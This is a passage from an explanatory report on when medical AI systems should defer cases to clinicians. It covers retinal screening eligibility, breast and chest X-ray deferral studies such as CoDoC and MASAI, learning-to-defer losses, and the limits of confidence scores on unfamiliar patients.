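The FDA authorised the device for people aged 22 or over who have diagnosed diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy. Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use* also lists contraindications, or reasons not to test someone who otherwise qualifies. It excludes patients who are pregnant or who report blurred vision, floaters or vision loss that glasses cannot correct. It also excludes anyone diagnosed with macular oedema (swelling at the centre of the retina), advanced retinopathy, radiation damage or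 a blocked retinal vein. Patients are also excluded if they have had retinal surgery, laser treatment or eye injections, or have a medical reason to avoid the camera's bright light.

Most of these limits match the trial that supported the authorisation, so the label roughly covers the population the system was validated on. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled only people aged 22 or over without a diagnosis of retinopathy, and excluded people with the same symptoms, eye diseases and treatments. The label adds pregnancy, which the trial's list of exclusions does not mention.

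The rules also escalate care for some patients. Digital Diagnostics advises anyone with floaters or blurred vision to contact an eye care provider immediately. These patients may have a problem that needs prompt treatment, and a routine screening result could falsely reassure them.

The label also restricts clinics to one camera, the Topcon NW400. This guards against the kind of failure described earlier, when a retinal system misread scans from another manufacturer's machine. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the new trial that Digital Diagnostics ran at eight primary care sites in 2023 when it developed a version for a handheld camera. The handheld camera takes one image per eye with less contrast and covers less of the retina, so the original trial could not show how accurate the system would be with it.

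### From photograph to referral

In the 2018 trial, testing an eligible patient went as follows:

1. A staff member photographed each eye twice, with one image centred on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision.
2. A quality algorithm checked whether the four images showed the right area of the retina, and whether their focus, colour balance and exposure were good enough. If they failed, it indicated whether the problem was the field of view or the image quality.
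3. The operator could make three attempts. If all three failed, the operator widened the patient's pupils with eye drops, which could take up to 30 minutes, and had three more.
4. Once the images passed, the diagnostic algorithm ran. Separate detectors looked for signs of retinopathy such as tiny bulges in blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and a further algorithm combined their outputs into one result for the patient.

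The test screens for "more than mild" retinopathy, which the trial defined as level 35 or higher on a standard severity scale, or macular oedema, in at least one eye. Patients at this stage need to see an eye specialist, while those with milder disease need only a yearly check.

The trial enrolled 900 people at ten American primary care practices. The operators had never photographed eyes before and received four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images of the same patients' eyes, and expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded those images without seeing the software's results. The table covers the 852 patients who received an expert grade and lists the follow-up that Digital Diagnostics recommends in *Indications for Use* and on its product page, *LumineticsCore*.

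| Result | What the clinic should do | Patients in the trial | Of whom had more than mild retinopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | Refer to an eye care professional | 238 | 173 |
| Not detected | Test again in 12 months | 581 | 25 |
| Insufficient image quality | Retest, or refer if eye drops have not helped | 33 | 10 |

Abràmoff and colleagues report 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity. These figures come from a statistical model, partly because the trial had recruited extra high-risk patients to find enough cases. The raw counts give 87.4% (173 of 198) and 89.5% (556 of 621). An almost identical system had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. The researchers attribute the fall to the more demanding reference standard, the novice operators and a less selected group of patients. IDx, which developed the product, funded the trial, and Abràmoff led the company. But an outside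 firm locked the software and held the images until the trial ended.

The software gave a diagnosis for 819 of the 852 patients, which in selective prediction is called a coverage of 96.1%. It was wrong for 90 of those 819 patients, a selective risk of 11%. Of these errors, 65 were unnecessary referrals and 25 were missed cases.

Only 76.4% of participants got a result without eye drops, so if the trial had stopped after the first three attempts, about a quarter would have had none. That is close to the Thai rejection rate, but the comparison is rough because the Thai figure counts images rather than patients. If a clinic takes one photograph of each eye and the system rejects a fifth of all images, between 20% and 40% of patients will have at least one rejected, depending on how often both of a patient's images are rejected. The trial still suggests that a second round of attempts with eye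 drops can spare many patients a referral.

An unusable photograph can also be a sign of disease. Ten of the 33 patients without a result (30%) had more than mild retinopathy, compared with about 24% of those with a result. The group is too small to show that the rates differ, but there is no reason here to assume that a patient with an unusable image is healthy. Cataracts, which cloud the lens of the eye, also made usable pictures harder to get. Digital Diagnostics warns that a patient with no result after eye drops may have sight-threatening retinopathy or a cataract, and should see an eye care provider. The same reasoning supports some form of specialist review for the rejected images in Thailand, even though many of those patients may have been healthy.

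### A sharp photograph of another disease

The quality algorithm checks only whether a photograph is clear enough to read, so it can pass a sharp image of a disease that the diagnostic algorithm has not learned to recognise.

The trial included a few such patients. Among the 819 whose images passed the check, 11 had an enlarged optic cup, a hollow in the optic disc that can be a sign of glaucoma. Another 26 had drusen (small deposits) or thinning of the layer beneath the retina, which can be signs of age-related macular degeneration. IDx-DR is not meant to detect either disease. It returned "detected" for 5 of the 11 and 13 of the 26, which would have sent them to an eye specialist, though some may have had no retinopathy. It returned "not detected" for the other 19, and a clinic relying only on that result would advise them to be tested again in a year.

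Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that a third of the six unflagged patients with enlarged cups, or about two of the 819 patients, had some form of glaucoma. They caution that these are observations only, since the trial was too small to measure accuracy on other diseases. They note that evidence for the benefits of early detection is much stronger for diabetic retinopathy than for glaucoma or macular degeneration. A retinopathy screening programme that misses those diseases has therefore not necessarily failed, but a patient or doctor may mistakenly take "not detected" to mean that the eyes are healthy.

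The contraindications do little to prevent this because they depend on what the patient or clinic already knows. A patient with a known blocked retinal vein is excluded, but someone with an undiagnosed blockage and no symptoms can still qualify for the test. Digital Diagnostics aims the product at people who are not under the care of an eye specialist, who are the least likely to have such a diagnosis on record.

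Regular eye examinations are supposed to fill the gap. The label advises people with diabetes to see an eye care provider for glaucoma screening. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, likewise relies on patients seeing their eye care professional as usual to check for other diseases. But Abràmoff and colleagues report that fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations, which is the reason for offering the test in primary care. The patients the test is most useful for reaching are therefore the least likely to have these examinations. Software could help only if it included a separate off-distribution detector.

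### Rules that depend on clinic staff

Put together, the conditions for using IDx-DR form a selection rule:

g(x) = 1 if the patient is within the intended use, has no contraindication and has images of sufficient quality; otherwise g(x) = 0

The rule does not use the model's confidence in its diagnosis. It works like the age check suggested earlier for the infant with the cough.

Federal regulation requires the maker to state many of these limits. When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it created a legal category for retinal diagnostic software with its own requirements. Makers must test their software under the conditions in which they expect clinics to use it, and provide training for users. The label must describe the patients in the trial and warn against using the device to screen for other diseases.

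Excluding ineligible patients is mainly the job of clinic staff. The software checks image quality, but the FDA's description of it mentions no check of age, pregnancy or medical history. Staff have to ask patients about floaters and check their records for past laser treatment. If they don't, the software can give an ineligible patient with clear photographs a result that looks like any other.

Doctors may also deliberately use a device on patients or conditions that its label does not cover. US federal law generally allows this off-label use if the device is legally marketed, and the FDA instead restricts how the maker can promote the device. For clinicians, the intended use is therefore closer to strong advice than to a legal prohibition, although hospital policies and the risk of a malpractice claim may make it more binding in practice. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports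 that the maker of IDx-DR accepts liability by contract, which gives the company a reason to want clinics to follow the label.

Off-label use can have benefits, because strict limits also exclude people whom the test might help. The FDA's decision used no data on children, and the label excludes everyone under 22, although younger people with diabetes can also develop retinopathy. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a randomised trial, ACCESS, in which an autonomous AI system raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed eye screening to 100%. Higher completion does not show that the system is accurate in young people, so the trial does not justify ignoring the age limit, but it does give makers a reason to test their products on younger patients and seek a wider authorisation.

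### Limitations and human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places duties on both the makers and the users of high-risk AI, a category that includes many AI medical devices. Under Article 13, the maker must provide instructions that cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could endanger health or safety. Where appropriate, the maker must also include the system's performance for the specific groups of people it is intended for.

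Article 14 requires makers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limitations and can disregard its output or stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. The human oversight needed depends on the system's risks, autonomy and setting, and the Act does not require a clinician to reread every image.

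Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems, such as hospitals, to follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The FDA's conditions for retinal software apply to the maker instead.

These duties do not yet apply to AI medical devices. The EU published the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, on 24 July 2026, and it took effect three days later, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the new application date for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, including medical devices. The duties could change before then. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a separate European Commission proposal from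 December 2025 that would make the EU's medical device rules the main framework for these products.

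## Breast screening and chest X-rays: learning which cases to pass to a radiologist

The eligibility rules for IDx-DR do not take into account how well an eye specialist would do with the same patient. Researchers in breast screening and chest radiology have tried to make deferral depend on how the model and the radiologist compare. They use past cases with a known model score, radiologist's opinion and true diagnosis to work out which cases the model should handle and which should go to the radiologist.

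### Two thresholds in German breast screening

In Germany's screening programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms, and a consensus conference discusses any that either of them finds suspicious. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated an arrangement called decision referral, in which software takes over part of one radiologist's reading. The model gives each examination a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning that cancer is more likely. Two thresholds then determine who decides:

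- Below the lower threshold, the model classifies the examination as normal.
- Above the upper threshold, the model classifies it as suspicious.
- Between the two, a radiologist reads the images without seeing the model's opinion.

The team chose the thresholds on validation data. In their main configuration, 97% of cancers scored above the lower threshold and 98% of normal examinations scored below the upper one. They then applied the same thresholds to 82,851 examinations from two screening sites that had supplied no training data.

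| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| The model, for every case | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The model was less accurate than the radiologists overall but did better on examinations with extreme scores, so combining them worked better than either alone. The model correctly cleared 63% of examinations without a radiologist. With a different pair of thresholds, it cleared 73.8% with about the same sensitivity as a radiologist. Another pair cleared only 44.5% but raised sensitivity to 93.3%, with more false alarms than the radiologists produced.

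This retrospective study included only cancers that screening had found. It therefore left out cancers that both radiologists missed, which makes the sensitivity of both the radiologists and the model look higher than it was. The simulation also assumed that radiologists would accept all of the model's confident classifications. The tests excluded machines from smaller manufacturers, which had produced 12.3% of the original examinations, so they provide little evidence about the model's performance on unfamiliar equipment. Vara, which makes the software, funded the work and employed several of the researchers, including Leibig.

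A confidence threshold still does not flag cases where the model is confidently wrong. If the model wrongly gives an unusual patient a very low score, only the programme's second radiologist could catch the error.

### How CoDoC finds the scores at which a clinician does better

Google researchers developed a more general method, CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), and published it in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. The preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022), presents it as an add-on for diagnostic models that a hospital cannot alter. For each past case, CoDoC needs the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis from a biopsy or laboratory test. It does not use the images.

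The method has four steps:

1. The developer sets a cut-off θ, above which the model's answer is "disease".
2. CoDoC estimates how scores are distributed in four groups of past patients: those with the disease whom clinicians caught or missed, and those without it whom clinicians cleared or wrongly flagged.
3. For every possible score z, it calculates whether deferring would do more good than harm.
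4. It defers new patients whose scores fall where the benefit is positive, and lets the model answer the rest.

The third step depends on which side of θ the score falls. Below it, the model clears everyone, so a clinician can help only by catching disease and can do harm only by raising false alarms:

benefit of deferring at z = λ · p(z | disease) · (share of diseased patients clinicians catch at z) − (1 − λ) · p(z | healthy) · (share of healthy patients clinicians flag at z)

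Here p(z | disease) is how common the score z is among patients with the disease, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much sensitivity matters relative to specificity. Above θ the model flags everyone, so the roles reverse, and a clinician helps by clearing healthy patients and does harm by missing disease.

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 women score just below θ and ten of them have cancer. The model would clear them all. A radiologist would catch seven of the cancers and recall 60 healthy women, which is about nine false alarms for each extra cancer found. Another 10,000 women have scores near zero, and two of them have cancer. A radiologist would catch one and recall 300 healthy women. A programme that accepts up to 50 false alarms to find one more cancer should defer the first group to a radiologist and let the model clear the second.

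Hospitals often have few past cancers to learn from, so many thresholds may perform equally well on the old cases, and a simple search for the best one gives no good basis for choosing among them. CoDoC uses kernel density estimation, which spreads the influence of each past case over nearby scores. This turns a jagged estimate into a smooth curve that crosses zero at definite points. Dvijotham and colleagues found almost no difference between the two approaches when they had plenty of data. On a New York dataset with only 26 cancers available for fitting, CoDoC did better on new cases.

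### CoDoC on past mammograms and tuberculosis X-rays

The researchers tested CoDoC on British and American mammograms and on chest X-rays from Dhaka, Bangladesh. Each cell in the table gives sensitivity, then specificity.

| Test | Clinicians alone | Model alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK breast screening, deferring to two readers plus arbitration | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% | 68.3% / 96.9% |
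| New York breast imaging, deferring to one reader | 96.7% / 84.5% | 86.7% / 70.0% | 96.7% / 90.9% |
| Dhaka tuberculosis screening, manufacturer 3 | 89.4% / 62.4% | 89.7% / 62.7% | 89.2% / 67.7% |
| Dhaka tuberculosis screening, manufacturer 5 | 89.4% / 62.4% | 92.8% / 69.1% | 91.8% / 71.7% |

In the British test, CoDoC reduced human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. Sensitivity looks low compared with the German study because the British data also include cancers found up to 39 months after screening. Dvijotham and colleagues report that false positives fell by 25%, but the specificities in the table imply a reduction of about a fifth, from 3.9% of healthy women to 3.1%.

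The New York result is based on few cancers, although it looks more impressive. The full dataset had 61 examinations with malignant lesions, which the team split evenly between fitting and testing. A sensitivity of 96.7% therefore means catching 29 of about 30 cancers, and the model's 86.7% means catching 26.

In Dhaka, clinics used chest X-rays to decide who should have a sputum test for tuberculosis. The data covered 23,954 people and included readings by radiologists and five commercial AI systems. CoDoC raised specificity for three of the systems by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points without a meaningful loss of sensitivity, but it did not significantly improve the two strongest. Manufacturer 5's higher specificity in the table came with lower sensitivity, and a hospital could make the same trade by moving the system's own cut-off.

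The researchers tested whether a more flexible rule would have worked better. They let CoDoC defer cases in up to ten separate score ranges and fitted it directly to the test cases, which gave it an unfair advantage. It still barely improved on the two strongest systems, because radiologists did not beat those systems by enough at any score to make deferral worthwhile. A radiologist might still notice a disease that a tuberculosis product does not look for, such as a lung tumour, but the study did not count such findings.

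In the British data, the model raised more false alarms than radiologists did among women over 70. CoDoC deferred these women's cases more often, although it had no information about age, because their scores were more likely to fall in the range where it defers. This is encouraging, but it helps only groups whose scores tend to fall in that range.

All of these tests used old records, so neither CoDoC nor the German simulation could measure how radiologists would behave once software had taken over some of their cases. The team presented the workflow as a proposal in *Nature Medicine* and elsewhere, and Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) describe the research as "purely theoretical" in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*.

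### What happened in working screening programmes

Two large prospective studies have since tested AI in breast screening, and in both of them a radiologist still read every examination.

| | Low score | Middle score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leibig and colleagues, simulation | Model clears the woman | Radiologist decides | Model flags the woman |
| PRAIM, Germany | Two radiologists, with a "normal" tag | Two radiologists, with no AI opinion | Two radiologists, with an alert if one sees nothing suspicious |
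| MASAI, Sweden | One radiologist | One radiologist | Two radiologists |

PRAIM used a version of decision referral at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared 260,739 women whose images at least one radiologist read with AI support with 201,079 women whose radiologists worked without it. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000.

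Radiologists chose when to use the AI software, and some used it mainly for examinations it had already tagged as normal. That left the comparison group with more difficult cases. The researchers adjusted for the radiologists involved and the model's tag. The adjustment matters a good deal because the unadjusted detection rates were closer together, at 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000. Several authors worked for Vara, which supplied the software.

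With the alert for high scores, the radiologist decides first and the software then prompts a second look, which is the reverse of deferral. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them. These cases led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or fewer than three recalls per cancer.

The "normal" tag comes closer to letting the model decide alone. In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women from the 154,891 tagged examinations and found 20 cancers. If the model had made the decision, those 20 women would have received a normal result, but 1,885 others would have avoided an unnecessary recall. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that clearing every tagged examination automatically would have reduced reading work by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, with a cancer detection rate still 16.7% higher than without AI.

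That estimate counts only cancers that somebody found. Radiologists who did not use the AI software found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the model would have tagged as normal, or 2.3 per 10,000. In the AI group, radiologists found 1.3 per 10,000 examinations tagged as normal. The difference could be due to chance or to which examinations radiologists chose to read with AI, but the tag may also have led some radiologists to look less carefully. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds would help show whether it did, but Eisemann and colleagues had not yet completed that follow-up.

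MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, does have figures for those interval cancers. The AI software scored each examination from 1 to 10. Examinations that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those that scored 10 went to two, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

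*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for almost 106,000 women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This difference could be due to chance, but the results show that the AI group did not do meaningfully worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Reading workload fell by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

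MASAI is strong evidence for using a model to decide how much attention radiologists give each woman. In selective prediction terms, the model's coverage was zero because it never answered by itself. If it gave an unusual patient a misleadingly low score, one radiologist still read her images. The trial therefore cannot show how safe it would be to remove that radiologist.

### The learning-to-defer objective

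CoDoC is one example of learning to defer. The general method trains a selection rule, or router, to send each case to whoever is likely to do better on it. Let f be the diagnostic model, m the clinician's answer and y the true diagnosis. As before, g(x) is 1 when the model answers for patient x and 0 when it defers. Training looks for the rule with the lowest expected loss:

L(f, g) = E[ g(x) · 1{f(x) ≠ y} + (1 − g(x)) · (1{m ≠ y} + β) ]

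The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false, and β is the penalty for using the clinician's time. The first term counts the model's mistakes on cases it keeps. The second counts the clinician's mistakes on deferred cases and adds β for each referral.

Suppose the model has a probability p(x) of being right about this patient and the clinician has a probability q(x). Answering then has an expected loss of 1 − p(x), and deferring has an expected loss of 1 − q(x) + β. The best rule follows directly:

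defer if q(x) − β > p(x)

The penalty for deferring therefore depends on how likely the clinician is to be right, whereas Chow's rule uses a fixed penalty d. A model that is 80% likely to be right should keep the case if the clinician has a 75% chance of being right, but should defer if the clinician has a 95% chance and β is less than 0.15.

Developers can train f and g together, which allows the model to specialise in the cases it will keep. Hospitals usually cannot do this, because the manufacturer owns the model and regulators have authorised a fixed version. In the two-stage form, developers train only the router and leave the model unchanged. CoDoC is a simplified version of this form, in which the router takes only the model's score as input instead of everything in x.

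Counting mistakes as 0 or 1 makes the loss hard to minimise directly, so researchers use a smoother substitute. With a fixed model and one clinician, a common version is:

loss for one case = 1{f(x) = y} · ℓ(answer) + (1 − c) · ℓ(defer)

Here c is the cost of deferring this case, including any mistake by the clinician, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the router gives less weight to the option in brackets. If only the model was right about a past patient, the first penalty dominates and training pushes the router towards letting the model answer. If only the clinician was right, the second penalty dominates and training pushes the router towards deferring. Each additional clinician adds a term.

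### Deferring to a radiologist who can see the model's answer

The extra term can also represent the same radiologist working with the model's advice. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested a router that could let the model answer, defer to an unaided radiologist, or defer to a radiologist who sees the model's output. Most earlier research simulated the clinicians' answers, but this study used Collab-CXR, a public set of 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI assistance.

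Each decision concerned one of 14 possible findings on one X-ray. Different radiologists had read different images, so the team pooled their opinions into a single composite reader. This removes differences between individual radiologists that might be useful to a hospital's router.

| Who answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
| Radiologists with AI guidance | 92.3% |
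| Classic learning to defer, with two options | 92.0% |
| Learning to defer with guidance as a third option | 97.5% |

The best router deferred 38.2% of cases and left the rest to the model. Classic learning to defer did no better than using the model alone. The more theoretically grounded loss function reached at most 94.4% with the third option, which was worse than a simple loss function that predicted whether each reader would be right.

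One of the routers that reached 97.5% received only the name of the condition, without the X-ray, the model's score or any information about the patient. Adding the image did not improve this type of router's accuracy, and in the simplest version reduced it to 94.4%. A router given only the condition's name sends every question about that condition to the same kind of reader, whoever the patient is. For a question about consolidation in the three-month-old with a prominent thymus, it would choose whichever reader had done best on consolidation in the past, without information about his age.

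The size of the gain is also puzzling. A router that chooses by condition alone can reach 97.5% only if the best reader for each condition averages 97.5%. Since each type of reader averages about 92% over all conditions, their strengths would have to differ greatly between conditions. The classic router could have exploited any such differences between the model and unaided radiologists, but it produced no gain. Sun and colleagues suspect that it overfitted, learning accidental patterns in a small dataset.

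The team repeated the experiment on two larger collections, CheXpert and VinDr-CXR, and reached 98.8% and 96.9%. Both contain real radiologists' readings but none made with AI guidance, so the team simulated the guided readings and the model's answers. They chose the simulated error rates to resemble the pattern in Collab-CXR. Agreement between the three results is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three independent tests, and confirming the gain would require a larger set of real guided readings.

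### When the recipient is less accurate than the model

In Dhaka, the radiologists' help did not improve the results of the two strongest tuberculosis systems. This could become common as models improve, and some people may conclude that deferral will soon do more harm than good.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a system, MAI-DxO, that lends some support to this objection. It works through simulated cases step by step, asking questions and ordering tests before it makes a diagnosis. On 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist doctors who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% for the system and 47% for the doctors.

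Whether deferring a case helps or harms depends on who receives it. In an invented example, suppose MAI-DxO handled 100 of the difficult cases and would be right about 73 of the 80 it was most certain about and ten of the other 20, for a total of 83. If it deferred those 20 to a generalist who solved 36% of them, the generalist would get about seven right and the total would fall to 80. A specialist who solved 15 of them would raise the total to 88.

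The doctors in the comparison were generalists. *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) relays an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that specialists or teams of doctors would normally handle cases this hard. The article also reports that Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Until that study has results, the comparison covers only simulated patients, whose relevant facts are available to any doctor or system that asks for them.

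Average accuracy does not determine whether a model or a radiologist should read a particular case. The German mammography model was worse than radiologists on average, but it was still right to leave the examinations with extreme scores to it. A model that is better than radiologists on average may still need to pass some cases to them, and patients outside its validated population are obvious candidates. Even if the adult X-ray model outperformed most doctors on adults, a paediatric radiologist could recognise the infant's thymus immediately.

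Whether the condition q(x) − β > p(x) holds therefore depends on the hospital as well as on the model. If the only doctor available at night is less accurate than the software even on the software's doubtful cases, passing them to that doctor adds delay and errors. The hospital would do better to arrange remote access to a specialist, order a further test or give the doctor the model's answer as guidance. To choose, it needs to know how accurate each option is on the kinds of cases it plans to defer, which a published average does not show.

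### Moving a router to another hospital

A router is trained for a particular model, group of clinicians and patient population, and a change in any of these can make its choices wrong. The invented figures below show the accuracy of the model and the local reader in two score ranges. Hospital A fitted the routing rule to its own records, and hospital B uses the same rule.

| Model's score | Rule from hospital A | Model / reader at A | Model / reader at B |
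|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Model answers | 99% / 97% | 92% / 97% |
| Middle | Defer | 80% / 90% | 80% / 75% |

At hospital B, a different scanner makes very low scores less trustworthy, but the router still leaves those cases to the model. It sends middle-range cases to a less experienced reader, who does worse on them than the model would have. The rule is now wrong in both ranges, and the problem can't be detected from the scores alone.

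Routers can still work well at new hospitals that are similar to the original ones. Leibig and colleagues' thresholds kept their advantage at two new German sites without adjustment, although these belonged to the same national programme and used the same makes of machine as the original sites. CoDoC also improved results for British radiologists whose readings had not been used to fit it.

CoDoC needed new data for a larger change of setting. Dvijotham and colleagues tested a mammography model at an American community screening centre where it had not been trained, and its accuracy fell. Radiologists there also worked differently, reading alone and with access to three-dimensional images. The team refitted CoDoC on 8,783 local cases, 139 of them cancers. The refitted CoDoC improved sensitivity by 6.9 percentage points over the radiologists at similar specificity, or specificity by 3.2 points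 at similar sensitivity. They did not change the diagnostic model, which suggests that a hospital can recover some of the lost accuracy by refitting only the router.

The researchers report that as few as 40 local cases were enough to beat both the model and the clinicians. Collecting them may still be difficult. At that centre's rate of cancer, 40 consecutive cases would include fewer than one cancer on average, so a hospital would have to search its records for more cancers. It would also need true diagnoses, which may take years to appear for women whose cancers screening missed.

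A hospital may need to refit its router after a software update, even if it never moves the router to another site. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a commercial mammography model on the same examinations. The older version gave its top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. That is an improvement, but under a rule like MASAI's it would also change which women's mammograms a second radiologist reads.

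Refitting works for kinds of patients who appear in the local records often enough to affect the estimates. A woman with a rare condition may be unlike anyone in a set of 40 past cases, or even 8,783. The router will then treat her like earlier patients who received the same score, even if she barely resembles them.

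## Whether confidence scores and anomaly detectors catch unfamiliar patients

If unfamiliar patients usually received low confidence scores, treating them like earlier patients with the same score would do little harm. The way a network computes confidence doesn't guarantee this, but it could still happen in practice. Several teams have tested whether it does by having a model defer its least confident cases and measuring how well it performs on the rest.

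### Deferring the least confident cases

A model's confidence can be a poor guide to its accuracy even when patients are similar to those it was trained on. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) trained models to predict 25 conditions from intensive care records and chest X-rays, then tested them on other patients from the same dataset. One model, MedFuse, had an average area under the curve of 0.739 when it answered every case. Removing its least confident predictions should have raised this figure, but it fell to 0.705 when averaged over all thresholds. Deferral helped for some conditions, but for others the area under the curve stayed near chance.

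Rarity explains part of this. If 7% of patients have a condition, a model will usually be most confident when it answers "absent". If we keep only its most confident answers, most of the remaining patients won't have the condition, and the few who do will be the ones the model missed most badly.

Lechuga López and colleagues attribute the failure to miscalibration that varies by condition. MedFuse's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 2 percentage points overall, but by 49 points among patients who had the condition in question. The 49-point figure overstates the problem, because a model that gave everyone a 7% risk would be perfectly calibrated for the condition above yet 93% confident in the wrong answer for every patient who had it. The main result, the fall in the area under the curve, does not depend on this measure. Giving rare conditions more weight during training narrowed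 the gap but did not reliably improve deferral.

Deferral worked much better in a test on liver tumours, where the patients did change. Kutlu, Çolak and Akbulut (2026), in *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, trained three types of network to outline tumours on CT scans. All 103 training patients had received a treatment that changes how tumours look on a scan, while most tumours in the test data were untreated. The team measured how well each outline matched an expert's:

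overlap = 2 × shared volume ÷ (predicted volume + true volume)

Scores range from 0 for a complete miss to 1 for a perfect match. The best network averaged 0.685 on patients like those in training and 0.366 on 118 patients from an outside dataset. When it deferred the 30% of cases with the lowest confidence, the average for the remaining cases rose to 0.516, and complete failures fell from 28.8% to 7.2%.

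Nearly all of this gain came from removing cases that scored close to zero. The network drew no outline for 22 patients, and the team set its confidence to zero for them. Deferring those 22 alone raised the average to 0.450. The 35 deferred cases had an average overlap of 0.01 and a median tumour volume of 1.9 mL, compared with 27 mL for the rest. Only 1.9% of the training patients had less than 5 mL of tumour, compared with 31.4% of the test patients. Low confidence therefore did identify unfamiliar patients whose tumours the network failed to outline accurately.

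A clinic might see less benefit. Every patient in this test had a tumour, so an empty outline was always a mistake. Among ordinary patients, many empty outlines would be correct, and deferring all of them would send scans of healthy livers to a radiologist.

The benefit also depended on the type of network. The transformer's highest confidence averaged about 0.98 on scans where it failed completely, compared with 0.41 to 0.46 for the other two networks. Deferring half of the transformer's cases raised its average overlap to only 0.392. A threshold that kept 70% of its cases in one outside dataset kept only 40.7% in another, so a hospital that copied the threshold could get twice as many referrals as expected.

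A gain in overall accuracy can also hide dangerous errors. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026) used 837 endoscopy images of one resolution to develop a system that recognises abnormal findings, then tested it on 5,909 images of other resolutions. Its accuracy was 68.3% on all test images and 85.2% on the quarter where it was most confident. In that quarter, specificity was 98.5% but sensitivity was only 61.1%.

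These figures imply that the quarter contained about 525 abnormal images and that the system called about 200 of them normal. They also imply that about 18% of the images the system confidently called normal were abnormal, although Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues conclude that deferral reliably picks out normal cases.

The change in resolution was probably not the only cause. A version trained and tested on a random mix of resolutions reached 96.6% accuracy, but it also had several times as many training images. Recalibrating the original system on labelled images from the new resolutions cut its calibration error from 0.172 to 0.036. The standard recalibration method, temperature scaling, doesn't change how cases rank by confidence, so a rule that defers the least confident three quarters would defer the same images as before.

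Sometimes a model's most confident answers are worse than the rest. In *Rescuing referral failures during automated diagnosis of domain-shifted medical images*, Srivastava, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained networks on retinal photographs from the United States and tested them on photographs from India. A standard network's area under the curve (AUC) fell from 0.91 when it referred the least confident half of cases to a clinician to 0.82 when it referred 70%, although performance should rise as more cases are referred. The network had given some healthy Indian patients very high disease scores, so referring more cases removed correct answers and left these confident mistakes behind.

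The team found two remedies. One ranks "diseased" and "healthy" answers separately and refers the same share of each, which raised the average area under the curve across referral rates from 0.87 to 0.96. The other adds unlabelled photographs from both countries to the training and penalises the network for using features that reveal the country. It raised the average to 0.98 but requires photographs from the new population in advance.

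### How detectors measure unfamiliarity

Developers have several ways to build an off-distribution detector.

Ensembles are the method most similar to ordinary confidence scores. Developers train several networks for the same task, using different starting values or samples of data, and treat disagreement as a warning. This works only if the networks respond differently to unfamiliar patients. In the liver study, the three types of network failed largely on the same patients, and averaging the best two changed the overlap score from 0.366 to 0.364. In the endoscopy study, deferring cases based on a five-network ensemble's uncertainty gave an average accuracy of 0.786 across coverage levels, compared with 0.779 when using a single network's confidence.

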